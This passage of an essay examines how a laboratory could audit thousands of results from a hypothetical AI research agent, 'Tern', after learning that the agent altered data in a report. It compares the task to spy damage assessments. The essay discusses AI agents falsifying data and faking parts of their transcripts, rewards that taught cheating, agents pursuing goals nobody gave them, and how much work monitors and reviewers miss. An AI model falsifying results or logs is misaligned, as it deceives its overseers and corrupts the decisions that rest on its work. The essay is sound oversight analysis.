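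The laboratory can narrow the list with logs of what Tern opened and changed. Ames's reviewers had no such record of his conversations in Rome. But some of the agents METR investigated had faked parts of their transcripts, so the laboratory should rely mainly on logs stored where Tern could not change them. It can check whether the logs are complete by picking some of Tern's known results at random and looking for the log of each, as METR did with messages from the agents' board.

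The reviewers then need a date from which to doubt Tern's work. A spy changes sides at some point in his career, but a model's weights normally stay the same while a laboratory uses a given version. If the fault came from training, Tern had it from the start, and a good record in the early months does not show that the work from those months can be trusted.

Suppose the laboratory switched to a second version of Tern in June. June is the obvious starting date, but the first version may have the same fault if the laboratory trained it in a similar way. Reviewers can give both versions the September task many times and see how often each alters the data. If the first version also does it, they should move the starting date back to January. New instructions, a new tool or an outsider's tampering may also have caused the fault, so reviewers should find the dates of those changes too. They should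 also check a few results from before whatever date they choose, because the Ames team's starting date was too late for Polyakov.

The laboratory can stop using Tern at once, whereas the FBI left Montes in her job for eleven months while it gathered evidence. The laboratory should still keep a working copy of Tern for the reviewers. METR could not run the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI had locked it away.

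### Results a reviewer can check without trusting Tern

The reviewers can then sort the 10,000 results by how someone who believed nothing Tern wrote would check each one. Faster programs are among the easiest to check, because anyone with the original and the new version can time both and rerun the correctness checks. For example, Anthropic regularly gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version that still passes the same correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

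Reviewers can also rerun an experiment if they have the code and data, and with AI this takes much less work. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they scored close to the maximum. But rerunning an experiment also repeats any mistake in its code.

A correct number can still lead to a wrong conclusion. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude agents had worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers the agents closed. Two people had closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. A reviewer could recalculate and confirm that score.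 But Anthropic acknowledged that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it uses in its products, so the score could have misled someone who relied on it when training a large model.

Mathematics shows the value of an independent check. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI did not distrust the model, but readers faced a similar problem to Tern's reviewers because they had a large body of work and could not take its author's word as proof. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from a test of about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical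 proofs*. In August, by contrast, OpenAI had published Lean proofs for all the results in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

A Lean proof remains useful even if the laboratory stops trusting its author, because the computer checks every proof by the same rules. Someone still has to confirm that the statement the computer checked is the one the author claims to have proved, and look for added axioms, which are assumptions Lean accepts without proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) discusses both problems.

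Anders Hansen's team at the University of Cambridge found a mismatch of this kind in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the Lean proof does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If Hansen is right, mathematicians can use the theorem, but anyone who wants to reuse the paper's method still has to check it by hand.

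The other 58% or so of the main results in the October release had no Lean proof, so reviewers had to read them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others had taken from it. OpenAI corrected fourteen other manuscripts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

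A laboratory could reduce the unchecked share by having a model translate the remaining proofs into Lean. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and 17 more to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The laboratory could even use Tern for this if people read the final statements, because Lean would reject a false step regardless of its source.

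Most of Tern's work cannot be checked automatically, as a proof can be in Lean. Its judgements about what was not worth doing are the hardest to check. If Tern advised the laboratory in April to give up on a method, reviewers have no experiment to rerun. Montes could similarly have misled her readers by leaving reports out. The reviewers would have to try some of the ideas that Tern rejected.

### What the users relied on

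The laboratory next has to find out who used Tern's results and what decisions they based on them. It should ask users this before telling them which results it doubts, as Teresa Roberts did at the Pentagon.

The laboratory can answer part of the question from its records, by tracing which programs call Tern's programs and which experiments used Tern's data. OpenAI could identify within a day the two manuscripts that depended on the sign error, whereas in 2003 the American agencies had no electronic record of which papers relied on which sources. The laboratory should start with Tern's work on tests. If Tern wrote the program that scores other models, a mistake there could affect every decision the laboratory has based on those scores.

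If a researcher read one of Tern's summaries in May and lost interest in a method, the records will not show it. He may not remember it either, especially if he was supervising a dozen agents. One Anthropic employee, quoted by the company, described days when everything breaks, "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Roberts asked officials to recall reports up to ten years old, but each of Tern's users may have to remember hundreds of results from a few months.

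### Questioning copies of Tern

Ames and Hanssen could each give only one account of what they had done, and they had reasons to distort it. The laboratory can start a hundred fresh copies of Tern, ask them all the same question and compare the answers. The copies won't remember the September report unless the laboratory shows it to them, so they cannot confess to altering the data. But they can explain how they would approach the task. If forty of them propose removing inconvenient data, that would be important evidence about the September report.

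The copies' work is better evidence than their answers to questions. Reviewers can give the copies some of Tern's old tasks, along with others whose answers the reviewers already know. Soviet intelligence tested Philby in a similar way in 1944, when it compared his documents with those of other sources. The laboratory can repeat the test as often as it likes. To see what causes the fault, it can change one thing at a time, such as the wording of the instructions or the promise of a score.

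Outsiders can rarely do this. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that a panel of mathematicians set up to advise AI companies had urged them to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power behind each mathematical result. OpenAI published estimates of the computing power but not the model's name or the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The laboratory that used Tern should have all three, if it kept them.

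### Labels and recalls

The laboratory should label all 10,000 results as doubtful on the first day, before it knows which are wrong. It has to attach the label to the result itself, because the DIA's separate warning about Harith did not stop analysts from using his report. A reviewer can remove the label once someone has checked the result without relying on Tern.

The laboratory should withdraw a result when a reviewer finds a serious flaw in it, and suspend any result that nobody can check soon and that would do great harm if wrong. OpenAI's handling of its three withdrawn manuscripts is a fairly good model for withdrawal notices. The company kept the earlier versions public and added a note to each manuscript describing the gap. It has been more cautious with a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles. Five physicists are holding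 the proof back until they are convinced it is correct.

Withdrawing everything the researcher produced would discard good work, as withdrawing all the Ames reports would have done. If a report favouring one training method were recalled, people might also take the recall as evidence for a rival method.

Programs are harder to recall than reports. If Tern wrote 80% of the laboratory's code, removing it would stop the laboratory's work, and removing even one program could break others that depend on it. Someone would have to rewrite the code piece by piece, starting with the programs that protect the laboratory's systems, prepare training data or test other models.

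### How well reviewers find flaws

All of this depends on reviewers noticing what is wrong, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is not very encouraging. In 2025 Guijin Son and colleagues built a test called SPOT from 83 published papers containing 91 errors, each serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best AI model found about 21% of the errors, and only about 6% of the problems it reported were among the 91. Today's models are much better at mathematics and programming, so they would probably do better, but it is unclear by how much. People wrote these papers, and flaws in AI-written work may be different.

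Human reviewers also miss flaws in papers written by AI. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers produced entirely by its system to a workshop at a machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to this, and the reviewers knew that a few submissions might come from AI. They scored one paper highly enough to be accepted. Sakana AI's staff found errors, including a citation to the wrong authors, and withdrew the paper as planned. One paper at one workshop is weak evidence about reviewers in general, and workshops have lower standards than journals.

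In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems that mathematicians had set as a challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warns that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". OpenAI first thought its answer to the second problem was probably right, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians examined it.

Anthropic has a more direct measure for software. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, which the company's engineers had missed. Anthropic did not say how often the reviewer would have raised false alarms.

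Nobody yet knows how many errors remain in OpenAI's manuscripts. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. If an internal audit did find them, OpenAI could have run it before publication.

Few experts can review each manuscript. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts linked to his field, of which seven seemed relevant to him and only one of those had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Melissa Lee of Monash University reported that a senior colleague could not follow the manuscript on a problem he had long found interesting. When she asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the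 prominent results, its answer described the result as a serious hallucination, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. That answer does not show that the result is false, and Lee would have needed an expert to decide between the conflicting AI outputs.

These findings suggest that a laboratory should not assume its reviewers will find more than half of the flaws unless it has tested the reviewers, for example by planting known errors in some of the results they review. None of the findings gives a detection rate for work like Tern's.

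### What a sample can show

Suppose checking one result thoroughly takes two hours. Checking all 10,000 would take 20,000 hours, or about ten people working for a year. The laboratory instead has reviewers check 300 results chosen at random, which takes 600 hours, and they find no flaws.

If a fraction *p* of the 10,000 results is flawed, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains no flawed results is about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, or 100 results. Finding none in the sample therefore lets the reviewers be 95% confident that no more than about 100 results are flawed, but they cannot rule out 100.

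That calculation assumes that reviewers notice every flaw in the results they check. If they notice only half, each check has a *p*/2 chance of revealing a flaw, and the limit doubles to about 2%, or 200 results. If they notice a third, as Anthropic's automated reviewer did with past bugs, the limit rises to about 3%, or 300 results. If they notice 21%, the rate in SPOT, it would be nearly 5%.

A sample is much worse at finding a few serious flaws. Suppose only five of Tern's results are wrong, but they include the program that scores other models and the report that led the laboratory to choose its main training method. A sample of 300 has about a 14% chance of containing at least one of the five, and if the reviewers notice only half the flaws they see, their chance of finding one is about 7%. The laboratory would probably announce that it had found nothing, and its estimate of the overall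 error rate would still be correct.

If the answers from Tern's users show that the laboratory's biggest decisions rest on 200 results, reviewers can check all 200 and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is still necessary because users may have forgotten, or never known, that some other result was important.

Flaws also come in groups, as when one sign error invalidated three manuscripts. A reviewer who checks a result that fifty others depend on may find the cause of fifty mistakes. But if Tern's flaws are concentrated in a few families of related results, a sample of 300 from only a few families is less reassuring than 300 independent checks. Reviewers should therefore spread the sample across families.

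### Reviewers with the same faults

If two reviewers working independently each miss half the flaws, together they will miss only a quarter. But if both overlook the same flaws, the second reviewer adds little, just as Golitsyn's agreement added little to Bagley's case against Nosenko.

The people who could check Tern's work have probably used Tern for months, and the AI systems that could check it may come from the same laboratory and have had similar training. Anthropic used Claude to judge whether Claude's coding sessions had succeeded and to rate how much of Anthropic's research Claude was leading. Claude was also the judge when Anthropic tested whether its models could choose a better next step than a human researcher had. In April 2026 its best model beat the human choice in 64% of 129 cases, but Anthropic had picked moments when the human had gone wrong. These judgements may all be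 correct, but a Claude judge may share the blind spots of the Claude model it is judging.

A model from another company would be more independent, though probably not completely, since developers train their models on much of the same public text. Checking with Lean, a stopwatch or a new experiment is safer than relying on any reviewer's opinion because none of these checks can depend on Tern's assumptions. The laboratory can also measure how much the reviewers' blind spots overlap by planting errors of the kind Tern makes and comparing which ones each reviewer misses.

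### The volume of output

Haver's team identified about 900 reports from nine years of suspect reporting. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and they made more than a billion decisions that month, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic's monitors check every action before it happens and blocked about one in 47,000, which would be at least 21,000 actions in the month. Another system reads the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and people see about 50 of those.

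These monitors look for dangerous behaviour and do not show how often the research is wrong. They would normally let through an experiment with a statistical error, as they should. But the figures show how little of such a system's work people can read, even when a company tries to watch it closely. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot check code as quickly as Claude writes it. After the laboratory stopped trusting Tern, the bottleneck would be far worse, because reviewers would have to read months of old work as well as the new work from Tern's replacement.

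Tern's reviewers have thousands of similar results, so they can estimate how often it fails at each kind of task. The Ames team had perhaps a few dozen sources to judge and little chance of learning anything from statistics.

### No handler and perhaps no motive

Deutch could look for Moscow's purpose behind the tainted reports, but Tern may have no handler and no plan. It may have altered the September data because its training had rewarded it for reporting success. OpenAI, for example, found that it had sometimes rewarded cheating by accident.

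In that case the reviewers should look for flaws where Tern could get a good score without doing the work, such as in experiments that nobody was likely to repeat. The laboratory's training records would be the best guide. Comparing Tern's reports for a common message might expose a foreign deception, but it might find nothing here, because the flaws would not necessarily support one another or favour any particular conclusion.

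The laboratory should not rule out a handler too quickly. Someone could have tampered with Tern's training data or instructions, which would make the damage look much more like that in a spy case. The reviewers would then have to ask who benefited from the false results and whether Tern had sent secrets out. Tern may also be pursuing an aim that nobody gave it. Copies of Tern may help to test these explanations, but different explanations could account for similar mistakes. A laboratory that settles on one early may read all the later evidence as support for it, as Nosenko's interrogators did.

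Reviewers assessing the damage a spy did can hope for a defector like Aspillaga or for the other side's files, as in Hanssen's case. If Tern has no handler, no such files exist, and the laboratory will have to rely entirely on its own logs and experiments.

### Successors trained on Tern's work

If the laboratory trained its next model on Tern's code, reports or answers, that model may have learned some of Tern's mistakes without keeping any record of where they came from. A recall notice can reach people and documents, but it cannot remove those mistakes from the model. The colleagues whom Montes had taught posed a similar problem, but reviewers could at least ask them which of their opinions came from her papers.

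The laboratory can list the training data that Tern wrote or selected, remove it and train the model again. For a large model this may cost many millions of dollars, so the laboratory might first train two small models, one with Tern's data and one without, and compare how often each alters results. If the model trained with Tern's data did so more often, that would be strong evidence that the fault had spread. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it had not, because a small model may not pick up a habit that a large one would.

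The fault can also spread in ways other than through data. Tern may have written the program that trained its successor, chosen the experiments that shaped it, or built the tests that the successor had to pass. Cleaning the training data would not fix a faulty test, so the reviewers would have to give the successor new tests that Tern had no part in writing, and do the same for any model built with the successor's help.

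This could become harder with each generation. OpenAI warned in September 2026 that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, and Anthropic expects that future versions of Claude may be able to improve themselves continuously. If a laboratory discovers a fault in Tern after building one successor, it has one more model to examine. If it takes twenty months, as the Ames assessment did, it may have several more, and the later models may have done much of the checking of the earlier ones.
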